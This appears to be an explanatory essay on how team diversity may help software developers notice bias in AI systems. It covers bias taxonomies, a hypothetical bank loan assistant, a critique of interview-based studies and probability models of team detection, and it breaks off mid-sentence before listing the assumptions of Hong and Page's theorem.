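# How Diverse Software Teams Can Surface Bias in AI Systems

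## What bias, AI development and team diversity mean

An AI system can serve some groups worse than others. A speech recogniser may mistranscribe certain accents, or a credit model may reject applicants who would have repaid. Many engineers, researchers and public bodies believe that a software team with varied members catches such problems sooner than a team whose members resemble one another. In guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) called diversity of experience, expertise and background among the people who train, test and deploy a system "a critical risk mitigant". Assessing that belief requires defining "bias" and "diversity" first, because people use both words to mean several things.

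Bias in an AI system is a systematic tendency of the system, or of the process that built it, to serve some groups of people worse than others without good reason. A speech recogniser that mishears everybody now and then is not biased in this sense, because its errors are not systematic. A lender may have good reason to treat people with and without an income differently. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from safety engineering to look for unfairness in organisations. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, they also accept that some distinctions are justified, and say that this depends on the distinction's context and purpose, on law and ethics, and on its effects on the people concerned.

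Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, to mean a systematic gap between a measured value and the true one. A model can be biased in one sense but not the other. A credit model that overstates every applicant's chance of repaying by five percentage points is statistically biased but may not disadvantage any group. A model that perfectly predicts which applicants a prejudiced loan officer would refuse is unfair even though it has no statistical bias.

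### A loan assistant, stage by stage

A bank might commission a phone assistant to reduce the number of enquiries that reach its loan officers. Callers answer six recorded questions aloud, speech-recognition software turns the answers into text, and a model turns the text into a score. Callers with a high score get an appointment with a loan officer, and the rest hear that they are unlikely to qualify.

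Developing an AI system begins with requirements, a written account of what the system must do. For example, a product manager and two engineers might write that a caller must be able to finish in three minutes, without thinking of deaf callers who use a relay service. Those callers need far longer because an operator has to read their typed messages aloud and type the replies.

Next the team gathers ten years of the bank's loan decisions and a collection of recorded calls. The loan records are accurate, but for much of that decade branch managers refused applicants from one district more often than equally solvent applicants from elsewhere. The recordings come from the bank's city branches, so they contain few speakers with rural accents.

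Design covers the system's structure and everything the caller encounters, including the order of the questions, the default settings and the option to reach a person. For example, a designer sets the line to hang up after four seconds of silence, which suits most people but cuts off some who stammer.

The model is the part that learns a pattern from the data. Someone has to choose the target variable, which is the quantity the model predicts, and decide how complex the model can be. The team picks a simple formula in which any fall in monthly income lowers the score. Seasonal workers therefore get lower scores when their income falls each winter, even though they repay on time.

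The engineers then test the assistant by calling it from their own office and calculating one overall accuracy figure. Suppose the recogniser gets 96 per cent of answers right for nine in ten callers but only 70 per cent for the rest, who are rural speakers. The overall figure is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4 per cent, which looks good.

After release, the public uses the assistant, and the setting in which it is used can change. A farm credit union might license it and use it with callers nobody had planned for. People the assistant has turned away may stop calling, and the bank's next batch of data will then include fewer people like them.

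Real projects loop back through these stages. The life cycle that Schwartz and colleagues drew up for NIST has four stages: pre-design, design and development, deployment, and test and evaluation. Testing runs continuously alongside the other three.

### Eight root causes

Much of the recent software-engineering work on this subject uses a list of bias types from a literature review, *Software Fairness Debt* (2024). De Souza Santos, Fronchetti and colleagues searched leading software-engineering conferences and journals from 2014 to 2023 by hand, found 39 studies of fairness, and sorted the causes of unfairness in them under eight headings.

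Cognitive bias is a systematic error in a developer's judgement, such as anchoring on a first idea or assuming that users resemble oneself. Requirements bias occurs when the description of what the system must do omits or misstates the needs of some groups. Design bias occurs when choices of interface, defaults or architecture suit some groups and hinder others.

Historical bias arises when accurate data records past unequal treatment and the system reproduces it. Societal bias arises when present norms and structures that disadvantage some groups enter the system through its goals, labels or use. Training bias arises when the training data represents groups unevenly, or when the way it was collected accidentally links group membership to an outcome. Model bias arises when modelling choices produce errors that affect some groups more than others. Testing bias arises when tests, raters or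 measures fail to reveal unfair behaviour before release.

| Type | Usual stage | In the loan assistant | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Any, often the earliest | An engineer on a fixed salary assumes that every caller can name one monthly income | Requirements bias, which sits in the document; cognitive bias sits in a person's judgement |
| Requirements | Requirements | The three-minute limit leaves out callers who use a relay service | Design bias, which can occur even when the written requirements are complete |
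| Design | Design | The line closes after four seconds of silence | Requirements bias, if nobody had written down that callers may need longer |
| Historical | Data | Correct records show that managers refused more people from one district | Training bias, which better sampling can cure; more of the same accurate records will not cure historical bias |
| Societal | Requirements, data labels, use | The bank treats unbroken full-time work as a mark of reliability, to the cost of people who care for relatives | Historical bias, which comes from past treatment; here the norm is still in force |
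| Training | Data | The recordings contain few rural speakers | Model bias, which can persist when every group is well represented |
| Model | Model | The formula penalises every fall in income, including a seasonal worker's | Training bias, if the data also contains few seasonal workers |
| Testing | Testing | The engineers test with their own voices and report one average | Training bias, which shapes how the system behaves; testing bias shapes what the team learns about it |

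Of the 39 studies, 14 discuss design bias, 10 training bias, 9 model bias and 5 cognitive bias. Historical, requirements and testing bias appear in three studies each, and societal bias in two. Some studies are counted under several headings. These counts reflect what software-engineering researchers have written about and are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs in practice. For instance, 22 of the studies belong to the field of software testing, yet only three name testing as a root cause.

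The categories in the table also overlap less than those in the review. De Souza Santos and colleagues count data that was "biased from its source" as training bias, though others would call much of it historical bias. Their description of societal bias includes both algorithms trained on biased datasets and unequal hiring into software teams. They also suggest that requirements bias may come from a lack of diversity when a team gathers requirements. Two of the definitions therefore already include a version of the diversity claim, so citing the classification as evidence for that claim would be circular.

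Some overlap is unavoidable because the eight names classify bias in two ways. "Requirements", "design", "training", "model" and "testing" refer to where in the work a problem enters, while "cognitive", "historical" and "societal" refer to its source. One flaw can therefore have two names. If the bank's team makes past approval the target variable, the problem enters through a modelling choice, but its source is the managers' old refusals, which then affect today's callers.

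One type of bias can also cause another. Broccia and colleagues describe the eight causes as interdependent. For example, a requirements bias can later turn into design or testing bias. In the loan assistant, if nobody wrote a requirement for relay callers, the designer working from the document would have no reason to lengthen the pauses or offer another channel. The tester would derive test calls from the same document and make none through a relay service. A colleague who spotted the omission during testing would have found a requirements problem late, when it costs more to fix.

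### Fairness debt

The title of the 2024 review refers to that rising cost. Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for a shortcut in the code that saves time now but makes every later change slower. The "principal" is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the "interest" is the extra work it causes while it remains. Social debt is the equivalent for people, where poor communication or an unresolved conflict gradually weakens a team. De Souza Santos and colleagues added fairness debt, the consequences that accumulate when development decisions leave unfairness unaddressed.

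Technical debt burdens the programmers who maintain the code and social debt burdens the team, whereas fairness debt falls largely on people outside the company. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, give the example of credit-scoring models that make it harder for lower-income applicants to obtain financial services. They add that such effects can become entrenched in institutions after release, so repairing the software may no longer be enough. Before launch, the bank can lengthen a four-second pause in an afternoon, but two years later it would also have to find the callers it had cut off, some of whom will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

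The metaphor is imperfect because a borrower normally notices the interest on a loan and so has a motive to repay it, whereas a team with fairness debt may notice nothing until someone complains, sues or writes a newspaper story about it.

### Two other classifications

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a shorter scheme in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), well before machine learning was common in everyday products. They divided bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and decisions. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, when knowledge in society changes or the actual users differ from those the designers expected.

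The eight-type list has no good match for emergent bias. When the farm credit union licenses the loan assistant, callers with irregular harvest incomes fare badly, although the system may have suited its intended city customers reasonably well. This could be classed as societal bias, which covers use, or as requirements bias, but neither label shows that the problem began when the setting changed. Emergent bias also limits what any development team can do, since some of these problems arise only after the team has finished its work.

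NIST's guidance sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human. Systemic bias results from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups, and it can arise without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias stems from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing and modelling. Human bias covers systematic errors in how individuals and groups think, from the first planning of a system to the interpretation of its output. Roughly, systemic bias includes historical and societal bias, statistical bias includes training and model bias, and human bias corresponds to cognitive bias. Requirements, design and testing bias have no separate category because all three kinds can occur at those stages.

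Schwartz and colleagues drew the scheme this way to argue that efforts against AI bias concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook the human and institutional sources. The eight-type list is more useful for questions about teams, since it points to particular pieces of work where a particular person might have spoken up. The two shorter schemes are better for asking whether the team could have done anything about the problem.

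### Kinds of diversity in a team

Demographic diversity means differences among team members in attributes such as gender, ethnicity, age and disability. Disciplinary diversity means differences in training and professional role, such as engineer, physician, designer or tester. Experiential diversity means differences in what members have lived through or worked with, such as being deaf, having claimed benefits or having spent five years in a call centre. Cognitive diversity means differences in how people take in information, reason and approach a problem. It is a separate concept from cognitive bias, and two people who reason very differently can still make the same error.

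Research on teams often divides diversity into different categories. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), an interview study that links diversity to noticing bias, uses a common division into social diversity (gender, age, race and ethnicity), informational diversity (education, technical knowledge and professional experience) and value diversity (beliefs, goals and guiding principles). It treats cognitive diversity as a further dimension. Informational diversity combines much of what "disciplinary" and "experiential" diversity separate, so a finding about it may not apply to either one alone.

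A team can be varied in one respect and uniform in another, so calling it "diverse" or "not diverse" without saying in what respect tells a reader very little. For *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 professionals on four AI projects. The group included nine data scientists, four designers, three programmers, three testers, two researchers and a manager, but 19 of the 22 were white, two were of mixed race and one was Black. Two participants had a disability and four were neurodivergent.

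Knowing that a person adds one kind of diversity to a team also does not show that they add another. Suppose the bank hires two engineers, a woman who grew up in Lagos and a man who grew up in Leeds. They may have taken the same degree, read the same textbooks and always received a regular salary, and both may overlook the seasonal worker. A third colleague with the same demographic attributes as the man from Leeds may have spent his twenties picking fruit and see the problem at once. Disability is a clearer example, since using a wheelchair gives a person no special knowledge of what it is like to ring a bank through a relay operator. Demographic attributes are relevant because they make certain experiences more likely, and so affect the odds that a person will notice a problem, but they do not establish what that person knows.

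Schwartz and colleagues recommend diversity "along social lines where bias is a concern", naming race, gender, age and physical ability. But they also say that relying on the demographic traits of staff to identify problems in how an organisation develops its technology is not sufficient and may not be fair, and they call for end users, subject experts, lawyers and social scientists as well. In the bank, for example, it could be unfair if colleagues expected the team's only Black engineer to speak for all Black callers on top of doing her own job.

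This vocabulary has become politically contested in the United States. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework is under revision. The earlier guidance by Schwartz and colleagues was still on NIST's website in May 2026.

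### Noticing, saying and fixing

The claim that diverse teams reduce bias combines three events that can happen separately: someone notices a bias, someone describes it in a way the team can act on, and the team changes the system. Surfacing a bias refers only to the first two.

Suppose a tester at the bank has a stammer, and the assistant hangs up on her. She notices the problem but may keep it to herself because she is new or does not want to discuss her speech with the whole team. If she reports it, the product manager may close the report because launch is nine days away. Either way, the assistant still hangs up after four seconds, so an outsider could not tell that anyone had noticed the problem.

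de Souza Santos and colleagues separated two of these events in their interviews, asking how professionals identify bias and, as a distinct question, how they address it. The answers differed in kind. Participants said they identified bias from outputs that did not match reality, from uneven performance across groups, from skewed training data and from odd behaviour in tests. They addressed it by gathering more data, adjusting models, managing the crisis when a problem had already become public, bringing in people from varied backgrounds and holding ethical reviews. One participant described trying to balance the data and not always having balanced data to work with, a case of knowing about a problem without the means to remove it. The step in between, whether the person who sees a bias tells anyone, had no question of its own.

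A system can also become fairer without anyone on the team noticing a bias. For example, the bank might switch to a cheaper speech recogniser that happens to wait longer for an answer, which would let callers who stammer get through. A fairer product is therefore weak evidence that the team surfaced a bias. A developer's memory of spotting one is also weak evidence that the product became fairer. Linking a team's discovery to a fairer product requires a record of who raised the problem, when they raised it, and what the team then changed.

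## What developers in diverse AI teams report

Software teams rarely record who first raised a bias, so researchers studying whether diversity helped usually have to ask the developers. De Souza Santos and colleagues gathered accounts from 25 professionals on four AI projects in one large software company between 1 June and 5 July 2024, and published the study in March 2026 as *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*. The participants were ten data scientists, five designers, four testers, three programmers, two researchers and one manager.

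The researchers used grounded theory, a method of building categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They interviewed participants in three rounds and adjusted the questions between rounds. They labelled the transcripts line by line with short codes such as "lived experience" or "context sensitivity", compared each new passage with earlier ones, and merged related codes into broader categories. They stopped interviewing when they heard nothing new, then asked some participants whether the categories matched their experience. They identified six roles that diversity plays in finding and reducing bias.

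### The four projects

Project A translates Brazilian Sign Language (Libras) into Portuguese text in real time. Project B builds predictive models and digital twins (computer models that mirror physical equipment) for a state-controlled oil and gas company. Project C tried out large language models in education. Project D is a robotic lipstick applicator for a Brazilian cosmetics company. The authors call it facial recognition, though its software has to locate a person's lips and doesn't need to identify the person.

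Confidentiality agreements prevent publication of the details of B and C. For A and D, the paper cites public announcements that identify the developer as CESAR, an innovation centre in Recife. CESAR (2023) traces the translator to a 2019 discussion at the computer maker Lenovo. A software developer there, who was fluent in Libras and volunteered as an interpreter, asked how the company's slogan about technology for all could include deaf people. Hearing-impaired employees of both organisations later served as trainers, testers and focus-group members. The team had 80 members, five of them hearing-impaired, according to CESAR (2024).

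The lipstick device is for people with motor or visual impairments. According to Grupo Boticário's *Beauty Meets AI* (2025), a camera photographs the face, software maps the lips and distinguishes their tone from the surrounding skin, and a robotic arm applies the colour. A second photograph is used to check the result, and the whole process takes two minutes. The company says the research team has 42 people, including engineers, product designers and "diversity specialists", a job title it does not explain.

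### Six roles for diversity

The first role is "diversifying perspectives for bias identification". One participant said their team had treated accessibility as a side issue until the presence of a deaf colleague made them reconsider how people would interact with the system. Another said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Neither participant specified which feature changed, but both described a real colleague and a real change of direction, which is more than most of the interview material offers.

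The next role is empathy, which participants described as the ability to consider how a system affects people unlike oneself. They thought developers could gain it by working with such people. One said that developers tend to focus on deadlines and technical output until the social consequences of a decision become clear to them personally. This is plausible, but it does not include an example of a bias that anyone found.

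Under "addressing systemic discrimination", a participant explained that computer-vision systems often misread dark-skinned people, and that a team without racial and cultural diversity may take longer to notice and fix the fault. This is a general expectation, but de Souza Santos and colleagues describe an actual incident in their 2024 paper on fairness debt, which is based on interviews from the same weeks and projects. A model recognised actions only when white people performed them, and the participant who described this said it was when the team realised the importance of diversity. However, the team apparently learned of the fault from the model's output, and the participant could as easily have meant diversity in the data as diversity among colleagues.

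As an example of inclusive decision-making, one participant described a project that planned from an early stage to include people with reduced mobility or visible physical conditions in the team. The participant said this led to fairer training sets.

The clearest report of a change comes under the role the paper calls "leveraging diverse expertise." A team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their pigment, and people with other visible skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent. The paper does not report who noticed the gap, whether that person had such a condition, or whether the model worked better for these users afterwards.

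Participants described diversity as a safeguard that spreads responsibility for catching bias across the team. One found fairness reviews more substantive in diverse groups because members drew on different experiences when judging possible harm. Another thought that even a structured ethics review could become superficial without real diversity.

Developers could have found several of these problems in other ways. CESAR's *Boticário Group* says that students on a six-week programme began the lipstick project by interviewing 263 women of different ages about their difficulties in applying lipstick. The students also recognised that the software would have to cope with mature skin, facial marks and lips of different contours and textures. One of them credited the group's mix of disciplines, but the interviews are a good explanation too. On the sign-language project, Lenovo's research director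 in Brazil listed skin colour, lighting, clothing and background colour as obstacles to video capture, so working on camera problems can also lead an engineer to consider skin colour. An AI assistant can raise the subject as well. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) tried out a chatbot that draws on fairness research, and it flagged skin tone and limited motor control for the lipstick device and diversity of signers for the translator.

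### How the authors link the roles to types of bias

In their discussion, de Souza Santos and colleagues link the six roles to the eight root causes of unfairness from the fairness-debt literature. The table lists those links, with a note on how far each of the cases above goes.

| Role of diversity | Types of bias the authors link to it | What the reported case contains |
|---|---|---|
| Varied perspectives | Cognitive, requirements | A deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink the interaction design |
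| Empathy | Design, societal | A general remark about developers' priorities; no particular bias |
| Attention to discrimination | Historical | An expectation that less diverse teams notice failures on dark skin later |
| Inclusive decisions | Training, model | Early planning to include people with visible conditions, followed by fairer training sets |
| Mixed expertise | Training, model | A dataset revised to include people with vitiligo; no reported effect on the model |
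| Safeguard | Testing | An impression that reviews went deeper; no particular bias |

The authors inferred these links by comparing their categories with earlier literature. They did not count how often each type of bias came up in each role or measure whether any type became rarer. They acknowledge that the possible relationships between diversity and better bias detection rest on qualitative data and should be applied to other settings with caution.

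Some of the cases are a poor fit for the type of bias they are linked to. A vision system usually misreads dark skin because its training images contain too few dark-skinned people, which is training bias. Historical bias would require accurate records of past unequal treatment, and no participant's case in the paper clearly involves such records. The deaf colleague's case is at least as much about design bias as about requirements bias. According to the 2024 paper, participants also mentioned historical and requirements bias less often than other kinds, so the links to those two probably have the least evidence.

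The interview guide may explain some of the apparent breadth. Interviewers read out all eight types of bias with a short definition of each, then asked whether team diversity had helped address them in the project. A participant who then says that a team lacking diversity is more likely to build systems "with cognitive bias" may be repeating a term the interviewer has just read out.

### Weaknesses in the design

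The study presents all four projects as examples of diverse teams and does not compare them with a less diverse team doing similar work. It therefore cannot show whether team diversity contributed to the vitiligo dataset or the new interaction design. A less diverse team with the same client, budget and access to users might have done the same. An experiment can provide such a comparison, and *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports one on how teams prioritise requirements.

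The study also includes no measurements of the systems themselves. Error rates for darker-skinned signers before and after a reported insight, for example, would have shown whether it changed the product. The evidence is limited to what people remember noticing and what they believe about noticing in general. Many of the printed quotations are conditional. For instance, one participant said that an entirely white team might have nobody with the sensitivity to notice racial bias.

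It is also unclear how diverse the four teams were, because the paper gives demographics only for the people interviewed and does not break them down by project. Of the 25 participants, 20 were White, four were mixed-race and one was Black; 16 were men, eight were women and one was non-binary. Two had a disability. The researchers deliberately sought out people from under-represented groups, so the teams as a whole may have been less diverse than this sample. With only one Black participant, the study can show little about what Black developers notice, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not examine each dimension of diversity in depth.

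Some participants did not think their own teams were diverse enough. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025), another paper based on interviews from the same weeks and the same four projects, lists team composition among the obstacles to testing for bias. One participant said the team's lack of diversity had made some types of bias hard to identify, and another said the team had not always had people with the right experience. These complaints support the belief that diversity matters, but they also raise doubts about a study that presents the same projects as evidence of what diverse teams do. Other participants in the 2025 paper described an obstacle that a more diverse team would not have removed, saying that pressure for quick results had kept them from investigating bias in depth.

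The interview guide for the team-diversity study included an open question about any impact of having a diverse team, and the authors regard their framing as neutral. But the guide also included requests for an example of diversity helping to identify a bias and another of diversity helping to mitigate one. It had no request for a bias that a diverse team had missed, or for one that somebody with no relevant background had caught. Because participants were asked for examples only of successes, they probably described mostly successes.

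Participants also had social reasons to be positive. The authors removed names before publication, but the interviewers knew whom they were talking to, and the company had agreed to let its staff discuss the projects. Luiz Fernando de Lima, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gave CESAR as his affiliation. Praising diversity to a fairness researcher carries no risk for an employee, but describing an argument with a colleague might. Nobody reported conflict connected with diversity, although other studies of software teams have found it. The authors offer several possible reasons, including the maturity of the teams, the positive framing of the topic and the lack of anonymity. Repeated interviews do not solve this problem, because people under the same pressure will give the same agreeable answers. Checking the categories with participants does not solve it either, because participants could confirm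 that the authors had understood them and still be wrong about what had helped.

Interviews are still a sensible way to find out how diversity might help, though not how often or how much. The deaf colleague's case, for example, suggests a mechanism that other researchers could test.

### "Bias Smells" and the same interviews

Programmers use the term "code smell" for a pattern in code that hints at a deeper problem, such as a function that works but is very long. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, published in August 2026, de Souza Santos and colleagues apply the idea to fairness and propose six warning signs. Four are technical: training data that simplifies the real setting too much, unbalanced datasets, badly chosen performance measures and improvised testing. The other two concern people. "Individual diversity unawareness" means developers overlook differences among users,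 and "homogeneous team composition" means team members have similar demographic backgrounds, professional experience or lived experience.

The authors stress that a smell does not prove a system unfair. They set no threshold for team composition, so a manager could not use the indicator to decide whether a team of eight engineers from three countries is homogeneous. They also describe no team that missed a particular bias because its members were alike. The four quotations they print under this heading are general opinions about what diverse or uniform teams tend to do.

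The paper reaches a conclusion compatible with that of the team-diversity study, but it appears to draw on the same interviews. Both have the same four projects, interview dates and number of participants, and their demographic tables agree in every row. In one paper, participant P02 says that people who have not experienced a particular context will not necessarily have the empathy, sensitivity or care to check for bias. In the other, participant P4 says nearly the same thing, with the same sequence of verbs ("check, test, and analyze"). All four quotations about homogeneous teams have a close counterpart in the team-diversity study under a different participant number, and they look like separate translations of the same Portuguese sentences.

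The overlap also affects whether participants' comments on team make-up can be treated as unprompted. The interview guide printed in *Bias Smells* has no question on the subject, which would suggest that participants raised it themselves, but the guide printed with the team-diversity study asks about it repeatedly. In the team-diversity study, one participant's remark about plurality opening up possibilities begins with "Yes, for sure", as an answer to a direct question would. The corresponding remark in *Bias Smells* begins "But I truly believe". If both come from one conversation, as seems likely, the participant was responding to a prompt.

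*Bias Smells* adds two sources to the interviews. One researcher read two of the company's Slack groups, with 77 and 30 members, twice a week during three periods between June 2024 and February 2026, and the team also examined testing documents from Project B. Either source could have provided independent support for the claims about diversity, but the paper's only field note records a discussion about efficiency, accuracy and carbon footprint, and the paper cites no message or document about team composition. On diversity, the two papers therefore rest on the same set of interviews, with one reporting that diverse teams notice more and the other that uniform teams notice less.

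The size of that set is uncertain because the reported interview lengths do not match the reported recording time. Three of the 25 participants in the team-diversity study answered in writing, which leaves 22 live interviews. The shortest lasted 23 minutes, so the recordings should total at least 8 hours 26 minutes (22 × 23 = 506 minutes). The reported total is 4 hours 49 minutes, which is enough for only 12 interviews of the minimum length. The other papers from the same weeks give different figures.

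| Paper | Participants | Reported length of each interview | Reported total audio | Least audio the lengths imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preliminary Insights* (2024) | 22, three in writing | 23–42 minutes | Over 3 hours | 7 h 17 min |
| *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) | 22 | 15–25 minutes | Not given | 5 h 30 min |
| *The Role of Team Diversity* (March 2026) | 25, three in writing | 23–42 minutes | 4 h 49 min | 8 h 26 min |
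| *Bias Smells* (August 2026) | 25, three in writing | 17–35 minutes | Around 6 hours | 6 h 14 min |

There may be an innocent explanation. The totals might cover only part of the recordings, or the researchers might have split longer conversations by topic and timed the parts separately. The team-diversity study also reports 504 pages of transcripts. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, 4 hours 49 minutes of audio would produce fewer than 90 words a page, so the audio total may well be the wrong figure. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the researchers have published only selected quotations, not the full transcripts.

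## Why a different background might reveal a hidden assumption

The general argument behind cases like the deaf colleague's has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some biases in AI systems rest on assumptions that nobody on the team has stated.
2. An assumption is easier to see for someone it does not fit.
3. People's backgrounds affect which assumptions fit them.
4. Someone whom the assumption does not fit is on the team, speaks up and gets a hearing.
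5. Therefore a team with varied backgrounds surfaces more biases than a uniform one.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A bank's loan assistant hangs up after four seconds of silence. Nobody on the team wrote down the assumption that callers speak fluently, and probably nobody thought it explicitly. The four-second limit worked whenever the engineers tried it.

Many biases do not depend on a hidden assumption that a newcomer could reveal. The team may already know that its recordings come from city branches and launch anyway, because recording rural callers costs money. Other biases cannot be recognised from personal experience. A model that combines hundreds of variables can disadvantage a group through a pattern that no member of the group would recognise, although a table of error rates would show it. The premise still holds, because it covers only some biases, but these cases limit what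 it can support. If hidden assumptions caused one bias in five, a team that spotted every hidden assumption would still have to deal with the other 80%.

People who don't fit a system's assumptions can notice more because they see it fail and have a reason to ask why. A fluent speaker can call the assistant a hundred times without learning that the four-second limit exists, whereas a caller who stammers may run into it on the first call.

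Philosophers defend a broader version of this idea, called standpoint theory. Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist thinkers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marx's view that workers can understand capitalism in ways that owners have little reason to. They argued that social position affects what a person is likely to know, and that people disadvantaged by an arrangement can come to see features of it that its beneficiaries miss. A cleaner, for example, has to learn her employer's habits to keep her job, but the employer doesn't need to learn hers.

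However, people get used to bad service. A man who has been cut off by automated phone lines for twenty years may think this is normal or blame his own speech. Standpoint theorists generally accept this point. They hold that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on their position, usually with others who share it, and don't gain one automatically by belonging to a group. Outsiders can also learn what the disadvantaged know. A speech therapist who has never stammered would probably think of the pause at once. The premise is therefore true only as a claim about likelihood, so the bank has reason to consult the therapist too.

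### From a demographic category to a person's experience

Demographic categories predict rather poorly what a particular recruit knows, thinks or will notice, sometimes even when the difference between groups is large. Employers are tempted to use them as a stand-in for experience because they are usually easier to record. On commonly quoted figures, adult men who stammer outnumber women who do by about four to one. Suppose that one man in 60 and one woman in 240 stammers. Choosing a man for the bank's team then makes it four times as likely that the new colleague stammers, but there is still a 59 in 60 chance that he does not.

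In *Making the Difference*, the social scientist Scott Page (2007) argues that differences of identity and differences of thought are distinct but often go together, because people's training, practice and life experience shape how they see a problem. This is a claim about averages, and the link is stronger for some attributes than for others. A deaf colleague very probably knows how phone services fail deaf people, but being male probably gives a colleague no special knowledge of stammering. The difference also has to be relevant to the task. In Page's example, an engineer who thinks about the weight of car parts will probably have good ideas for saving fuel, but one who thinks about their colour probably won't.

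Page later qualified this point in an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, *Diversity isn't just about justice*. He said that identity diversity can improve a team's results when it correlates with cognitive diversity, but that an organisation that counts identities and ignores how people think will probably miss the benefit. This supports a weaker claim than many advocates make. A person's background does affect which assumptions fit them, but a manager who wants a particular experience on the team does better to look for it directly.

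### Being there, speaking up and getting a hearing

A person with the right experience helps only if she is on the team while the decision is still open, she says what she has noticed, and her colleagues take it seriously. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance and none affected the others, all three would happen about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). In practice they probably do affect one another, since someone whose colleagues ignored her last month has less reason to speak up this month.

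The argument is perhaps easiest to attack where it assumes that people will speak up and be heard, because the people an assumption does not fit often have the least standing in the team. In the interview with Farrell, Page conceded that people have to feel validated and trusted before they contribute fully. Managers can change how a team runs its meetings, often faster than they can change who is in it, but a varied team will surface more biases only if it lets those people be heard.

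### What one different member adds

A simple probability model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that n team members have chances p₁ to pₙ of noticing a given bias, and that whether one of them notices does not depend on whether the others do. The team misses the bias only if everyone misses it, so

P(team notices) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If five engineers each have a 2 per cent chance of noticing the four-second problem, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Replacing one of them with a colleague who stammers and has a 40 per cent chance of noticing it would raise the team's chance to 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.60, or 44.7 per cent. The bank would need a team of 30 engineers like the first five to match that.

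If the new colleague mentions what she notices only half the time, her chance of surfacing the bias falls to 20 per cent, and the team's chance is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.80, or 26.2 per cent. Her silence removes slightly more than half of the gain, even though the four engineers always report what they see.

The example is favourable to the newcomer because it concerns a bias that her experience happens to reveal. Suppose instead that the assistant has ten hidden biases, and that she has a 40 per cent chance of noticing one of them and a 2 per cent chance of noticing each of the others. On average, the original five would notice 0.96 of the ten, and the new team would notice 1.31. If the engineer who left had a 40 per cent chance of noticing some other bias, perhaps one in the scoring formula, the swap would not raise the average.

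In 2023 the mathematicians Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, built a fuller model that also multiplies chances of failure. In the model, only some skills from a list can solve a given problem, and a problem is harder when fewer skills can solve it. Suppose there are 20 skills, two colleagues have two each, and a skill that can solve a problem does so half the time. On the hardest problems, which only one skill can solve, a pair with identical skills succeeds 7.5 per cent of the time on average, and a pair with four different skills succeeds 10 per cent.

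Their computer security variant resembles bias more closely, because a team has to catch every flaw, not just one. Suppose two defenders each cover ten of 20 lines of attack, with a 70 per cent chance of blocking any line they cover. If they cover the same ten, they block each of those 91 per cent of the time and never block the rest. If they cover different halves, they block each of the 20 lines 70 per cent of the time. When an attacker uses two lines at random, the first pair blocks both about 20 per cent of the time and the second pair 49 per cent. A team checking a product with two hidden biases faces a similar problem.

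### Shared blind spots

All these figures depend on team members noticing problems independently, which is doubtful for colleagues with a common background. They may have shared blind spots, which are problems that everyone on the team is likely to miss for the same reason.

Suppose the five engineers took the same university course together, and the course covers speech impairments in only one year out of 20. Each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the four-second problem if they took it in such a year, and no chance otherwise. Each engineer's chance is still 2 per cent (0.05 × 0.40), so individual track records would look the same as before. But the team's chance is now 0.05 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 4.6 per cent, less than half the earlier figure.

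| Team | Chance if members notice independently | Chance if the engineers share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Six engineers | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Thirty engineers | 45.5% | 5.0% |
| Four engineers and the colleague who stammers | 44.7% | 42.6% |
| The same team, if she speaks up half the time | 26.2% | 23.5% |

An extra member raises the team's chance of noticing the bias by the probability that she notices it and everyone else misses it. For a sixth graduate of the same course, that increase is 0.16 of a percentage point. In the years when the course covered speech, her colleagues would very probably have noticed the bias already, and in the other years she would miss it too, so no number of such graduates can raise the team's chance above 5 per cent.

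Nothing in this calculation refers to demography. Five engineers of five nationalities who sat through the same course would have the same blind spot.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Advocates of diverse teams often cite a mathematical theorem. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 applicants picked at random. They argued that under certain conditions "diversity trumps ability", meaning that the random 20 will do better because the top scorers think too much alike.

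In their 2004 theorem on group problem solving, Lu Hong and Scott Page used "diversity" to mean functional diversity, or variety in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They left race, gender and other differences of identity out of the theorem, and warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust.

The problem solvers in the theorem are search rules. Each possible solution has a value, and exactly one solution is the best. A solver starts from some solution, searches in its own fixed way and stops when it finds nothing better. Its ability is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starting points. In a group, each solver can start where the last one stopped, so the group gets stuck only at a solution where every member would get stuck. The theorem needs these assumptions:

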